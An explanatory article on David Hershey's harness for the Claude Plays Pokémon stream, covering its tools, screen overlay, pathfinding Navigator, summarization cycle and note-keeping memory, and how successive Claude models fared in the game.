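# David Hershey's harness for Claude Plays Pokémon: tools, memory and summarization

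## What did David Hershey build, and what was it for?

Claude Plays Pokémon is a livestream on Twitch in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, plays the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Red. It went live in February 2025, the same week Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. David Hershey, who works on Anthropic's Applied AI team, had started the project about eight months earlier and wrote the program that connects the model to the game. A Claude model finished the game for the first time in May 2026.

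A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Claude also accepts pictures, which use tokens too. The context window is the most the model can take in at once, which was 200,000 tokens for the Claude in the first stream. The model itself retains nothing between requests, so if it needs to know what happened in the game five minutes ago, the new request has to include that information.

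A language model also cannot press a button, because it can only write. Developers get around this with tool calls. They describe a few available operations to the model, the model writes a structured request such as "press A", and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results is the harness (some writers call it a "scaffold"). People in the industry call a model an "agent" when it works through a long task this way, choosing each step based on the last result.

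### The game

In Pokémon Red, the player walks a boy around a map seen from above, catches creatures, and trains them by fighting other trainers' creatures in turn-based battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight strong opponents, the Gym Leaders. With all eight badges, the player can go through a cave called Victory Road to reach the Elite Four, a series of four hard battles followed by a final one against the champion.

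The game's opening matters most for the early results. The player starts in a house in Pallet Town, gets a first Pokémon from Professor Oak, and crosses the maze of Viridian Forest to reach the first gym. The cave of Mt. Moon, another maze, lies between the first and second badges. Almost nothing in the game happens until the player presses a button, so a very slow player loses only time.

### A place to practise

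Hershey's job is to help Anthropic's customers, and by mid-2024 some of the more successful ones were building agents. He wanted to experiment with building agents himself and chose the project he expected to be the most fun, he said in a podcast interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025). A colleague had already connected Claude to Pokémon as a small test. According to Inc.'s *Anthropic’s Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), the staff were inspired by a YouTube video about a program that had learned to play the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* also traces the project to Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 experiment in which 1.16 million people controlled a single game together by typing button presses into a chat.

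Hershey wanted to see what a general model that nobody had trained on Pokémon would do in the game with as little preparation as possible. The program in the video, by contrast, practised one game until it could play it.

From June 2024, Hershey built a handful of agent designs. He also tried published ones, including Voyager, NVIDIA's 2023 system for playing Minecraft. *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon*, from the podcast Latent Space, describes Voyager as more about the agent framework than the quality of the model. Hershey said he wanted to build something himself because that is how he learns. He compared this to a graduate-school exercise in which students wrote gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, from scratch, even though a library that would do it for them had just come out. He thought working with Claude was similar, because one learns a lot about a model by reading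 a great deal of what it writes and watching how it reacts to different prompts. He told Engadget, however, that he had delegated much of the programming to Anthropic's coding agent.

Hershey built the harness as a training exercise for himself. He later began returning to it whenever Anthropic released a major new model, and it became a way to measure them.

### The basic loop

Hershey calls the design "pretty simple". Its core is a cycle, and the blog post *claude plays pokemon*, an independent write-up of the first stream, describes the steps in order.

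1. The harness builds a prompt. Into it go descriptions of the available tools, a set of standing instructions (the system prompt), the notes that Claude has written for itself, and the recent conversation. The harness sends all of this to the model.
2. Claude reasons in writing about the situation and makes a tool call. The harness carries it out in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy on an ordinary computer, and returns the result, usually a new screenshot with some text about the state of the game.
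3. The harness checks whether the conversation has grown too long, and has Claude condense it if so.
4. The harness saves the game, the notes and the conversation, and the cycle starts again.

Hershey gave a small example in his May 2025 talk, *Claude plays Pokemon*. Claude decides to talk to the hero's mother in the first house and asks to press A. The next screenshot shows a dialogue box, so Claude can tell that the press worked and moves on to its next action. Hershey describes any agent the same way, as something that plans an action, takes it, learns from the result, and repeats until the goal is met.

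One trip round the cycle counts as one action, or step, even if it includes several button presses. When Hershey recorded the podcast, about three days into the stream, Claude had taken 16,884 actions, most of which had produced a screenshot. A window of 200,000 tokens would leave fewer than twelve tokens for each action, about enough for a short sentence but far too few for a picture. The third step and Claude's notes exist because of this limit.

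The cycle contains no plan for winning, so Claude decides where to go, whom to fight and when to give up on an idea. Hershey told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but that would have tested only how well it follows instructions, which everyone at Anthropic knew it did well.

Viewers can easily mistake the harness's contribution for the model's. Anthropic's staff voted in a poll to name Claude's rival in the game "Waclaud", after the Super Mario villains Wario and Waluigi, and Hershey admitted to Inc. that the name was in the system prompt. Early viewers of the stream were delighted by the name because they thought Claude had chosen it.

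Hershey published a teaching copy of the harness on GitHub, where anyone can read the code. This copy, *Claude Plays Pokemon* (the "Starter Version"), is less elaborate than the program behind the stream. It has a simple agent, a component that reads information from the game's memory, and tool calls that control the emulator.

### From the front door to the third badge

Claude 3.0 Sonnet, the oldest model in the record, never left the house in Pallet Town. Anthropic reported this in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the 24 February post in which it announced both the project and 3.7 Sonnet.

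The accounts differ slightly on the two models in between. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded model under the same name that October. On the podcast, Hershey recalled that the June model got out of the house and wandered, and that the October model got a little further and obtained its first Pokémon. Inc. reported that the June model had already caught a Pokémon and left Pallet Town, and that the October model did only slightly better and got stuck in Viridian Forest. These accounts conflict because the game does not let a player leave town without a first Pokémon. The gap is small, perhaps half an hour of play for a child, and in both accounts no model before 3.7 Sonnet had earned a badge.

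Getting Claude out of the house and as far as Professor Oak took "some ungodly number of hours tinkering", Hershey told Engadget. He posted clips in a channel of Anthropic's internal chat, where they gained a following. He considered streaming the October model's play publicly, but decided the model was too weak and the stream would have been over in about twelve hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then won three badges. The forum post *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* puts the run at 35,000 actions, or perhaps 140 hours. Hershey's count from the stream supports this estimate. He counted 16,884 actions in roughly three days, or about fifteen seconds each, and at that pace 35,000 actions would take a little under 150 hours. The same post says an average person finishes the entire game in 26 hours. The model, which counted as a breakthrough inside Anthropic, therefore took more than five times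 as long to get less than halfway through the badges.

Hershey attributed the difference to extended thinking, a new feature that let the model reason at length before answering. Anthropic credited both extended thinking and training for agent work. Anthropic's chart compares whole models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Hershey kept revising the harness as new models came out, and Anthropic's announcement did not specify whether the older models had played with the same version as 3.7 Sonnet. If they had not, some of the gap between them is due to Hershey's changes rather than to Claude. Those changes probably don't account for most of it. Hershey has said that his most common change for a new model was to delete things, and less help is unlikely to explain a jump from no badges to three. Still, the chart is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be.

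Claude's progress looked worse on the stream than on the chart. By the Thursday of launch week, Claude had spent more than 27 hours in Mt. Moon, and on a second run it needed 78 hours to get through the cave, according to *claude plays pokemon*. Hershey told The Information that he did not expect 3.7 Sonnet to finish the game. He was already worried about the Safari Zone, a later area that the player must cross in a limited number of steps. After a month and several attempts, Claude had not finished the game.

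### What question-and-answer tests miss

Most tests of language models in early 2025 were like exams, in which the model gets a prompt, gives a response, and is right or wrong. Hershey's examples were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. He said on the podcast that very few tests checked whether a model could take in new information, try something else and make progress.

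His customers were paying for this ability. Hershey told Inc. that a common complaint about earlier versions of Claude was that they would make a false assumption and then struggle to reverse course. Exams hardly expose this fault because each question ends before a wrong assumption can do further damage, whereas in a long task every later step builds on it. Hershey saw the pattern in Pokémon, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still guess wrong and waste hours on the guess, but older models "would kind of go on doing that forever".

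Tests of long work are scarce partly because the work is hard to grade. If a model spends ten hours on an open-ended job, someone has to judge how good the result is. Progress in Pokémon is easier to grade because Claude has either beaten a Gym Leader or it hasn't, and every player earns the badges in much the same order. Hershey called progress in video games "measurable and linear". Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, argued against relying on exams alone by comparing them to the SAT, the American college admission test, which does not tell you how smart someone is.

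Some evidence from outside the game supports the idea. In the same February announcement, Anthropic reported results on OSWorld, a test in which models operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began only somewhat ahead of its predecessor, and the gap widened as the number of steps grew, so a test that stopped after a few steps would have made the two models look nearly alike. Hershey similarly said that some of the benchmark scores looked close, but when he connected the new model to Pokémon, the difference was "night and day".

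Hershey explains such jumps by saying that something small often holds a model back. A model that cannot reliably click the right cell is useless with spreadsheets, and a slight improvement in clicking suddenly makes it useful. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for Pokémon as a measure of general ability. If one small skill lets Claude get through a long stretch of the game, a new badge may be evidence of little besides that skill. Hershey acknowledged this problem when he told Engadget that Claude might beat the game with a tiny set of new skills, "and then the benchmark is not that interesting".

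Claude's prior knowledge of Pokémon also makes the result harder to interpret. Anthropic had not trained Claude to play the game, but Claude's training data included text about it, and the model could name the Gym Leaders and the order in which to fight them.

The largest complication was that Claude was bad at reading the Game Boy's coarse pixel art, which Engadget gives as one of the main reasons it struggled. A player that cannot tell a wall from a path will wander around Mt. Moon for days however well it plans, and to an observer this looks much like poor planning. Hershey had to make up for some of what Claude could not see before he could learn anything about its persistence.

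## How does Claude see the game and act in it?

In the early 2025 version, the harness sent Claude a screenshot after every action, with a coordinate grid drawn over it, plus a short text of facts from the emulator's memory. Claude had one tool for pressing buttons, another (the Navigator) for walking the character to a chosen spot, and a third for editing its own notes. Anthropic's announcement listed basic memory, screen pixels, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around the screen. It omitted the facts from the emulator's memory, but Anthropic disclosed them when the stream opened, as Futurism (2025) reported.

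### The screenshot, the overlay and the readout

The Game Boy's screen is 160 pixels wide and 144 high. The character moves in steps of 16 pixels, so the screen shows an area of the map ten squares wide and nine high. A person fills one square, and human players guess the missing detail from a few dark pixels. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often guessed wrong when it did the same.

*Research Notes*, an anonymous tester's account of running three models on Hershey's public starter code, describes how they misjudged where the stairs were in the hero's bedroom. The starter code is not the program behind the stream, and the tester kept modifying it, but one of the models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stairs are at the back right. Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and (most of the time) OpenAI's o3 would head straight for the bed in the lower left or the plant in the lower right, confident that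 the stairs were there. They then typically wandered the room for 50 to 70 actions before finding the stairs by chance.

Claude also gets no information between screenshots. Engadget points out that it can't see the character walking or hear him hit a tree. Claude has to compare two screenshots to work out that he has walked into something.

Hershey had Anthropic's coding agent build the overlay, which prints coordinates on the squares of the screenshot and colours them red if they block the character or cyan if he can walk on them. The colours make up for Claude's trouble telling walls from floors. The coordinates let Claude name the square it wants to walk to. Claude was first run without them, and it was awful at using the walking tool because it did not know which square was which.

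The overlay reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. In the tester's runs, models still tried to walk through squares with a prominent red mark, and they still mistook stretches of open ground for buildings and searched them for a door. The colours also show only whether a square is open or blocked, not what is blocking it. In spring 2025, the streamed run reached a point where Claude had to cut down a particular tree but could not tell it from the ordinary ones around it. The overlay would mark both kinds of tree red because both block the way.

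The third input, the game-state readout, is text that lists the current area and the character's coordinates (such as "MT MOON B1F (5, 8)", a basement level of the cave), his money, badges and items, and the level, health and moves of each Pokémon on the team. A human player would open several menus to find most of this. Hershey added the readout to make Claude less likely to get confused when it misread the screen, and he described the readout to MLOps Community as "pretty minor".

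The tester thought that the location line, at least, mattered more than one would expect. Without it, the models would invent a location and act on it, and one speculated that it had teleported four cities away. With it, they sometimes argued that the line must be wrong. They stopped only when the prompt included a stern warning that the location came directly from the game's memory and was to be trusted absolutely. These are one person's observations, not a counted comparison, but in a similar case on the stream, Claude decided that the gym in Cerulean City was a burgled house elsewhere in the city and that the game's memory was wrong.

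According to the tester, the starter code sends the game information as about seven separate pieces of text. Claude handled this well, but OpenAI's o3 did not reliably read the same material until the tester moved it from the tool result to a follow-up message.

### Pressing buttons without looking

The button tool accepts a list of buttons, so Claude can ask for A, B, start, select and the four directions in any order, with pauses between them. The harness presses them all and returns one screenshot, taken after the last press.

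Sending button presses as a list saves time. An action took about fifteen seconds on the first stream, so six separate presses would take about a minute and a half, while a list of six would take about fifteen seconds. But Claude has to choose all six presses before it knows what the first one did.

Claude can't see the screen while its queued button presses run, which causes trouble in conversations. In Pokémon Red, the A button both starts a conversation with whoever the character is facing and brings up the next line. If Claude queues more presses than there are lines, the conversation ends and the leftover presses start it again. When an audience member at Hershey's May 2025 talk, *Claude plays Pokemon*, asked whether Claude did this, Hershey said, "All the time." In its written reasoning, Claude plans to press A many times and stop once the dialogue has finished, as though it could watch.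 Hershey compared this to registering 500 presses, closing your eyes, and finding out afterwards what happened.

Repeating a conversation wastes a few seconds, but the same habit can do lasting damage. A Pokémon can know only four moves. When it is about to learn a fifth, the player uses a menu to choose which old move to give up. Hershey has seen Claude overwrite a move there by accident, which was "quite bad" for its progress. Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, a machine-made summary of an April 2025 event where Hershey spoke, describes what is probably the same incident, in which Poison Powder replaced Tackle, the Pokémon's only attacking move. Walking carries a similar risk, because a wild Pokémon can appear partway through a list of steps, and the remaining presses then go to the battle menu.

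Hershey responded with a warning in the system prompt that Claude will not see the screen during a sequence of presses, and that there could be side effects. Allowing only one press per call would have removed the problem entirely but required many more calls. With the warning, Claude can still queue presses when a surprise would be harmless and make them one at a time when it wouldn't. This only works if Claude recognises the risky moments, which it can't do if it has misread the screen.

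### The Navigator

The Navigator exists because Claude was poor at judging the difference between where its character stood and where it wanted to go. It did a little better, Hershey found, if it only had to name the destination. A move with the Navigator goes like this:

1. Claude picks a square on the current screen, reads the coordinates from the overlay, and calls the tool with them, for example (6, 21).
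2. The harness checks the game's data for the walkable squares and calculates the shortest route across them.
3. The harness presses the direction buttons for that route, using the same emulator control as the button tool.
4. Claude gets a new screenshot and readout. If there is no route, or the character cannot stand on the chosen square, it gets an error message with the reason.

The second step is routine for a computer. One standard method marks every walkable square next to the character with a 1, every unmarked walkable square next to those with a 2, and so on until it reaches the target. Following the numbers back down from the target gives a shortest route.

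The example below is hypothetical. C is Claude's character at (5, 8), T is its target square at (5, 6), and # is rock. The rock continues to the left edge of the cave, so the only way around it is on the right.

```
            column
            4   5   6   7   8
row 6       .   T   .   .   .
row 7       #   #   #   .   .
row 8       .   C   .   .   .
```

With the button tool, Claude might notice that T is two rows up and send "up, up". The character bumps into the rock twice, and the new screenshot shows him in the same square. Claude might then realise that rock is in the way but think it ends at column 5, and send "right, up, up, left". The character steps to (6, 8), bumps into the rock twice, and steps back to (5, 8). The screenshot again shows him where he started, so Claude could easily conclude that the buttons have stopped working, even though he moved. The correct list is "right,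 right, up, up, left, left". If Claude thinks of it on the third try, the trip has taken three actions and twelve presses.

With the Navigator, Claude asks for (5, 6). In one action, the harness finds the same six presses, makes them, and returns a screenshot with the character on T. If Claude asks for (5, 7) by mistake, it at least learns from the error that the character can't stand there. The rock would be red in the overlay, so a player who used the overlay properly would avoid both failed attempts with the buttons, but the tester's models walked into red squares.

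Summify's summary calls the Navigator a "touchscreen", and like a touchscreen, it only lets Claude choose targets that are on the screen. A cave like Mt. Moon extends over many screens, so Claude has to choose one target after another, and the Navigator doesn't help it decide whether to go east or west next. If Claude mistakes the bed for a staircase, the Navigator will take the character efficiently to the wrong place. Hershey called the Navigator the only simplification he really made for Claude, though the overlay and the readout also simplify the game.

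### How Hershey designs a tool

At the May talk, another audience member asked how to combine an agent's small operations, such as pressing A, with large ones, such as walking to a place. Hershey answered that tool design tends to matter more than anything else in building an agent, and that the important thing is to be clear about what each tool is for. He first watches the model to see where it struggles. He then builds a tool to address that struggle and writes a description that explains what the model is bad at and why and when it might need the tool.

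Hershey created the Navigator after he watched Claude play a great deal and found that it was bad at getting around the overworld, the map outside battles. The tool's instructions tell Claude about this weakness and direct it to use the Navigator there, but to press buttons directly in battle, which it can do perfectly well. This makes sense because a battle involves reading text and choosing from short menus, with no distances to judge.

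A tool's description is easy to neglect. *Research Notes* reports that when the walking tool in the starter code was switched on, Claude "pretty much never used it". Adding coordinates to the picture removed one cause, but Claude still used the tool only occasionally. The tester also built a tool for attaching permanent labels to places on the map, so Claude could record where a door led. Getting Claude to use it took "aggressive coaching" in the system prompt, including an instruction to add a label after every door or staircase. Both cases fit Hershey's view that a model has to know when a tool is worth using, although coaching evidently doesn't always work.

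Developers can put this guidance in the tool's description or in the general system prompt. Hershey leaned towards the description. The two end up close together in the text Claude receives, so position makes little difference, but a description keeps each tool's instructions separate and uses a format Claude has seen in training. He thought Claude could manage 50 to 100 tools, but he worried that the more tools people write, the less likely they are to distinguish them precisely. The Pokémon harness has three tools, which is about as simple as a set of tools gets, and he warned that this made it a somewhat bad example.

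Some of Claude's failures can be fixed with a sentence in the prompt, but others need a tool. Claude pressed buttons blindly because it lacked information, and Hershey could tell it that it would see nothing until the end. Its poor eyesight is harder to fix with a prompt. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-made summary of Hershey's interview with Latent Space, reports that extensive prompting never got Claude to grasp an idea like "the middle of the screen". The Navigator works around this by doing the spatial calculation for Claude.

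### What Claude 4 changed

In the same May 2025 talk, Hershey relaunched the stream with a new model by pressing a key on stage to start a computer in his Seattle basement. He was there to explain two improvements in how the Claude 4 models used tools.

Claude 4 could return to extended thinking after seeing the result of a tool call and use it to question its assumptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a paragraph or so before each action, but its most elaborate planning came in its first message. Hershey thought these plans were terrible. Claude would only plan to enter its name, nickname its Pokémon and beat the game.

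Hershey's example was the name-entry screen, which appears in the first minutes of the game. The player moves a cursor around a grid of letters, and pressing left at the left edge moves the cursor to the right edge. Older models would do this by accident, find the cursor on the wrong side of the screen, and decide that the game had a bug. Hershey showed a passage in which the same thing happened to Claude Opus 4. It was stumped at first, then went back through the letters the cursor had passed over, worked out that the cursor had wrapped around, and carried on entering the name.

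The second improvement was parallel tool calling, which means making several tool calls in one response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Hershey called "frustratingly bad at this", would make one call and wait for the result. To talk to the hero's mother and note where she was, it needed two separate responses, with a new delay before the second began. Claude 4 could make both calls at once, along with six more presses of A to get through her dialogue. This saves time and tokens, though Hershey did not consider the ability remarkable and wished 3.7 had had it.

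Parallel calls don't prevent blind presses, however, and can make them worse, because Claude chooses all the calls before it sees the result of any. The six presses of A prompted the question about restarted conversations. Claude can safely make a note at the same time if the note records where the mother is standing, but it can't yet write down what she is about to say.

Hershey said Opus 4 read the Game Boy screen about as well as its predecessor, because customers weren't asking for better vision and he hadn't asked Anthropic's researchers to work on it. Its planning was much better. To get Flash, a move that lights up a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, the player has to catch ten species of Pokémon and then find a certain man in a building. Claude found the man, learned of the requirement, spent about 24 hours catching Pokémon without getting distracted, and went back for Flash. But Hershey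 guessed that the new model would be stuck in Mt. Moon, where success depends on reading the walls, for about as long as the old one.

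## How does Claude remember what has happened?

Claude took 16,884 actions in the stream's first three days, but a single prompt can hold only a few minutes' worth. Hershey's harness therefore has Claude replace the recent conversation with a short summary at regular intervals. Claude also keeps separate notes, called the knowledge base, which stay in the prompt after the summary replaces the conversation.

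### The thirty-action cycle

Hershey told MLOps Community that Claude takes 30 actions, summarizes them, takes another 30, and so on, like an accordion. One round of the early 2025 version went like this:

1. Claude plays. Each action adds its reasoning, its tool call and the result to the conversation, so the prompt keeps growing.
2. After about 30 actions, the harness asks Claude for a detailed summary of recent discoveries, battles, changes to the team and current goals.
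3. The harness clears the whole conversation, including the screenshots.
4. The harness puts the summary at the start of a new conversation, as Claude's own first message. The knowledge base stays as it was.
5. A second model call, the critic, reviews the knowledge base and gives Claude feedback. Claude then goes back to playing.

At about fifteen seconds per action, a round lasts seven or eight minutes. Over 16,884 actions, that comes to roughly 560 summaries.

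Anthropic now uses much the same method, called compaction, in its apps. When the context window is nearly full, the app holds back the user's next message, asks Claude to summarize the conversation so far, and replaces the conversation with the summary. The Pokémon harness instead asks for a summary after a certain number of actions, well before the window is full.

### What the prompt holds

Summify's summary of the Latent Space interview gives approximate sizes for the parts of the prompt.

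| Part of the prompt | Tokens | At a summary |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | about 1,000 | stays |
| Knowledge base | up to 8,000 | stays |
| Conversation, with screenshots | most of the rest | makes way for the summary |
| Whole prompt, including tool descriptions | up to about 100,000 | shrinks, then grows again |

Hershey's comments to MLOps Community support the outline, though he gave no token counts there. The two accounts differ on when the harness summarizes, which is after 30 messages according to Summify but after 30 actions according to Hershey. Hershey is the better authority, and the difference matters because each action produces at least two messages, Claude's request and the harness's reply.

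If the figures are right, about 90,000 tokens are left for 30 actions, or about 3,000 tokens each. At that rate, the full 200,000-token window would hold just over 60 actions, or around a quarter of an hour of play. All 16,884 actions would take about 50 million tokens, or 250 full windows.

Hershey could have let the conversation grow to twice the length before each summary, but a longer prompt costs more because the harness sends the whole prompt again for every action. With an average prompt of 50,000 tokens, Claude would have read more than 800 million tokens in those three days. Summify reports that extensive experiments with the harness can cost thousands of dollars. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide for developers, also recommends short prompts because old material eventually stops helping but the developer still pays for it.

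### Why summaries are not enough

Each new summary also has to cover the previous one, because the harness is about to clear it with the rest of the conversation. Claude can try to carry every useful fact forward, but then the summary "kind of bloats", as Hershey put it. If each round added just 100 tokens of lasting information, the summary would reach 56,000 tokens after three days.

Claude can also leave details out of the summary, and it then loses them for good. If it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular detail each time it rewrites the summary, that detail is more likely than not to be gone after fourteen rewrites, which take less than two hours of play.

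The knowledge base avoids the repeated rewriting because a note stays word for word as Claude wrote it until Claude changes it. In the first version, the notes had four sections: current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. Claude had a tool for adding, editing and deleting sections. It named the operation and the section and supplied any new text, and the harness returned a confirmation. When the character moved to another town, Claude could overwrite the old location instead of adding a line, so the notes did not have to grow as the game went on.

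Hershey gives an example of a note Claude could save: Electric attacks are super effective against Water Pokémon. Suppose Claude discovers this when its Pikachu wins a battle. The message on the screen stays in the conversation for the rest of the round, and Claude adds the rule to its knowledge base. At the next summary, Claude might record that it won the battle but not why. The harness then clears the screenshot with the message. Two days later, Claude reaches Misty, the second Gym Leader, who uses Water Pokémon. The rule is still in the prompt, so Claude can choose Pikachu without relearning the rule.

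Claude already knows this rule from its training data, but its knowledge of the game is unreliable. According to Summify, Hershey was unsure whether that knowledge helped, because it sometimes led Claude to state false things with confidence. Anthropic has said that the system prompt reminds Claude not to trust its own knowledge and to use the knowledge base. This makes Claude less likely to act on a misremembered walkthrough, but more likely to trust any false notes it has written.

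The size limit of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, allows less than half a token for each action in the first three days, so Claude has to be selective. Keeping the notes in the prompt also adds to the cost. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that developers pay a tenth of the normal rate for text the model has recently processed, provided that everything before it is unchanged. The early harness put the knowledge base before the conversation, so an edit to the notes would make the whole conversation count as new text. Anthropic advises developers to put updates in a new message instead.

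### What the critic could catch

Claude did not always edit its knowledge base carefully, so the harness had the critic read it after each summary. The critic looked for notes that contradicted each other, were out of date or lacked something important. It gave Claude feedback instead of rewriting the notes, and Claude decided what to change.

A reader who sees only the notes can easily notice that Claude has recorded the same building at two different places. A single wrong location is much harder to find, because nothing else in the notes contradicts it.

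An entry from the early stream shows the difficulty. Claude wrote that it was in Cerulean City at (21, 26), in front of the Pokémon Center, where the player heals the team. It listed the injured Pokémon, including a Pikachu called Bolt with 10 of its 36 health points, and planned to go inside. The entry is detailed and consistent, but Claude was standing in front of an ordinary house. It discovered the error a few steps later, when its attempts to enter did nothing.

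The game corrected this mistake quickly because Claude acted on the note straight away. Hershey later removed the critic.

### Lost notes and wrong notes

After the stream's second run, Hershey replaced the first memory system with short-term and long-term text files that Claude could edit, store and archive. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes a regular viewer who thought the new system was pretty good and improved Claude's navigation. In the third run, Claude deleted everything it had written about the route through Mt. Moon.

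Engadget reports that Claude, trapped in the cave, made its team faint on purpose to escape, since the game sends a player whose Pokémon have all fainted back to a Pokémon Center. The article describes this as one of Claude's more novel ideas. The plan worked, but it put Claude back on the side of the cave where it had started. Claude saw that it was outside, concluded that it had got through the cave, and threw the notes away.

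Claude deleted the notes because it was wrong about where it was, which it could have checked in the game-state readout that lists the current area. If it had finished with Mt. Moon, deleting them would have been reasonable, since old directions take up space, though it could also have archived them. The new memory system could store a map but couldn't stop Claude from deleting it too early. The harness had long since cleared the conversations in which Claude explored the cave, so Claude had nothing from which to reconstruct the route.

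False notes can do as much harm as missing ones. Viewers who followed Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, found that one wrong assumption in its notes could hold it up for days. The worst case was the Pokémon Mansion, a building late in the game where every switch opens some barriers and closes others. Claude could not work out which switch did what, and it kept recording mistakes and planning from them. It took 112,000 steps there to find the key it needed.

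A false note is especially harmful if it keeps Claude from looking somewhere. If Claude writes down the wrong door for the Pokémon Center, it will discover the mistake when it tries the door. But if it wrongly notes that a wall has no opening, it has little reason to go back and check, and the note stays in the prompt through every later summary.

### How the notes improved

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote plenty of notes but only sometimes acted on them, even though the harness included them in its prompt at every step. Viewers used to speculate about whether Claude would read its notes this time.

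Claude Opus 4's search for Flash in spring 2025 was the first success on a long task. The model had to keep track of its goal and how many species it had caught through about a day of catching Pokémon. In his talk *Claude plays Pokemon*, Hershey estimated that this involved about 100 million tokens of information, 500 times the context window of the Claude model in the first stream. He called the way Opus 4 carried out its plan "by far the best I've ever seen from a model".

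Hershey also told viewers that Opus 4 kept track so well that it became more distressed. It knew when it had spent 100 steps on a problem, and he had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong. Despite its better tracking, Opus 4 got no further through the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both models stopped at obstacles that also required them to see the screen correctly.

Opus 4.5 used its notes far more consistently. If it did something and wrote down how, it could usually do it again. In the Safari Zone, it searched systematically and found the move Surf, but it left behind a set of gold teeth, which the player trades for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. Claude needed Strength much later, after the 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion. It went back to the Safari Zone, followed the directions in its notes, and soon had the teeth. None of the conversation from its first visit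 could have remained in its context that long, so it succeeded because of the notes.

*Agent Harness Design* compares the files of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had mostly written down what characters in the game told it, and two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. One of these explained at some length that Weedle is poisonous and Caterpie is not. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had three badges and ten files, sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as knocking out Bellsprout before it could put Claude's Pokémon to sleep, and throwing away unneeded items before entering a dungeon because the bag holds only twenty.

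The newer notes are clearly more useful to a player. It's less certain that better notes produced the three badges, since Opus 4.6 also saw and reasoned better. It's also unclear which harness Anthropic used. Lance Martin, who wrote the article, thanks Hershey for discussions but does not identify the harness. Hershey's first memory system had sections rather than files, so Anthropic probably either reran the old model on a later version of his harness or used a different one.

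The same Opus 4.6 file contains a note that a certain basement wall is "CONFIRMED SOLID" along twenty squares, with the step number at which Claude decided this. The note saves Claude from testing the wall again if it is right, but a wrong note of this kind can delay Claude for days. Opus 4.6 also still deleted notes it needed. One viewer recalled that it had recorded what a floor switch looked like, which helped it with later switch puzzles until it deleted the note in an overeager clean-up.

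Anthropic's tests outside the game isolate the effect of memory a little better. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for hard-to-find information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.4 per cent without a folder for notes and 67.2 per cent with one. On the related BrowseComp, Anthropic varied how much summarization it allowed. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent regardless of the amount, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 to 84 per cent with the same setup. Some of the difference between the models' scores arises because the newer ones are better at searching in general. But Sonnet 4.5's flat result suggests that summarization helps only a model that is able to select what is worth keeping.

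The trend seems to have continued. According to the blog post *Claude Fable 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of that model, the same memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

### Could the harness just hide old screenshots?

Hershey told MLOps Community about his design, "I'm literally not sure this is the most optimal way to manage this." The guide by He compares the two methods Hershey chose, notes and summarization, with the simpler method of clearing old tool results and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged.

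*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested this third method against summarization. The tests used coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, so the results may not carry over to a game. In one condition, the agent kept its full history. In another, called observation masking, the harness replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. In the last, a model summarized 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten untouched.

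With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model they tried, the agent solved 53.4 per cent of the problems with its full history, 54.8 per cent with masking and 53.8 per cent with summaries. These differences are too small to mean much, but both methods cut the cost per problem by about half, from $1.29 to $0.61 with masking and $0.64 with summaries. Masking was the cheapest option in four of the five model configurations. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on did worse with both methods, however, falling from 40.4 per cent to 36.4 per cent with masking and 31.4 per cent with summaries.

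This supports Hershey's doubt, because Claude's summaries might help less than they appear to. But masking could not replace them, because the agent's own reasoning would still accumulate and the conversation would keep growing, only more slowly. The coding agents stopped after at most 250 turns. In an early test by Lindenbauer and colleagues, tool results made up about 84 per cent of the tokens in a turn. If the same were true in Pokémon, masking would still leave nearly 500 tokens per action, and 16,884 actions would fill the context window 40 times.

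Hershey could combine the two methods. By the same rough estimate, hiding all but the last ten screenshots and readouts would let a 100,000-token prompt hold about 135 actions instead of 30. Claude would then write fewer than a quarter as many summaries, so it would have fewer chances to lose information.

Losing an old screenshot is riskier than losing a file's contents, because the screenshot is harder to replace. A coding agent can usually reopen the file in one step. To see a cave wall again, Claude would have to walk back to it, and until then it would have only its own description of the wall, which might be wrong.

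## How minimal is the harness, and did it stay that way?

Hershey gave Claude less help than most people do when they build programs for playing Pokémon, but his harness was never quite as bare as he described it. It also changed a good deal between the first stream and the first completed game. He cut text from the prompt and removed the critic, but added tools.

### Why Hershey kept it small

Hershey had rejected a programmed route because it would only test obedience. He told Engadget that at one extreme, a model gets no preparation or guidance and learns everything about a game by itself. "I aim to be as close to that side as possible," he said.

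He also had a practical reason. When a model kept making a stupid mistake, Hershey would add a line to the prompt telling it not to. He called these lines "band-aids" and told MLOps Community that when a new model came out, deleting them all made it play much better. His interviewer had friends who build agents, and they said they almost had to start their prompts from scratch with each new model because it already handled the special cases.

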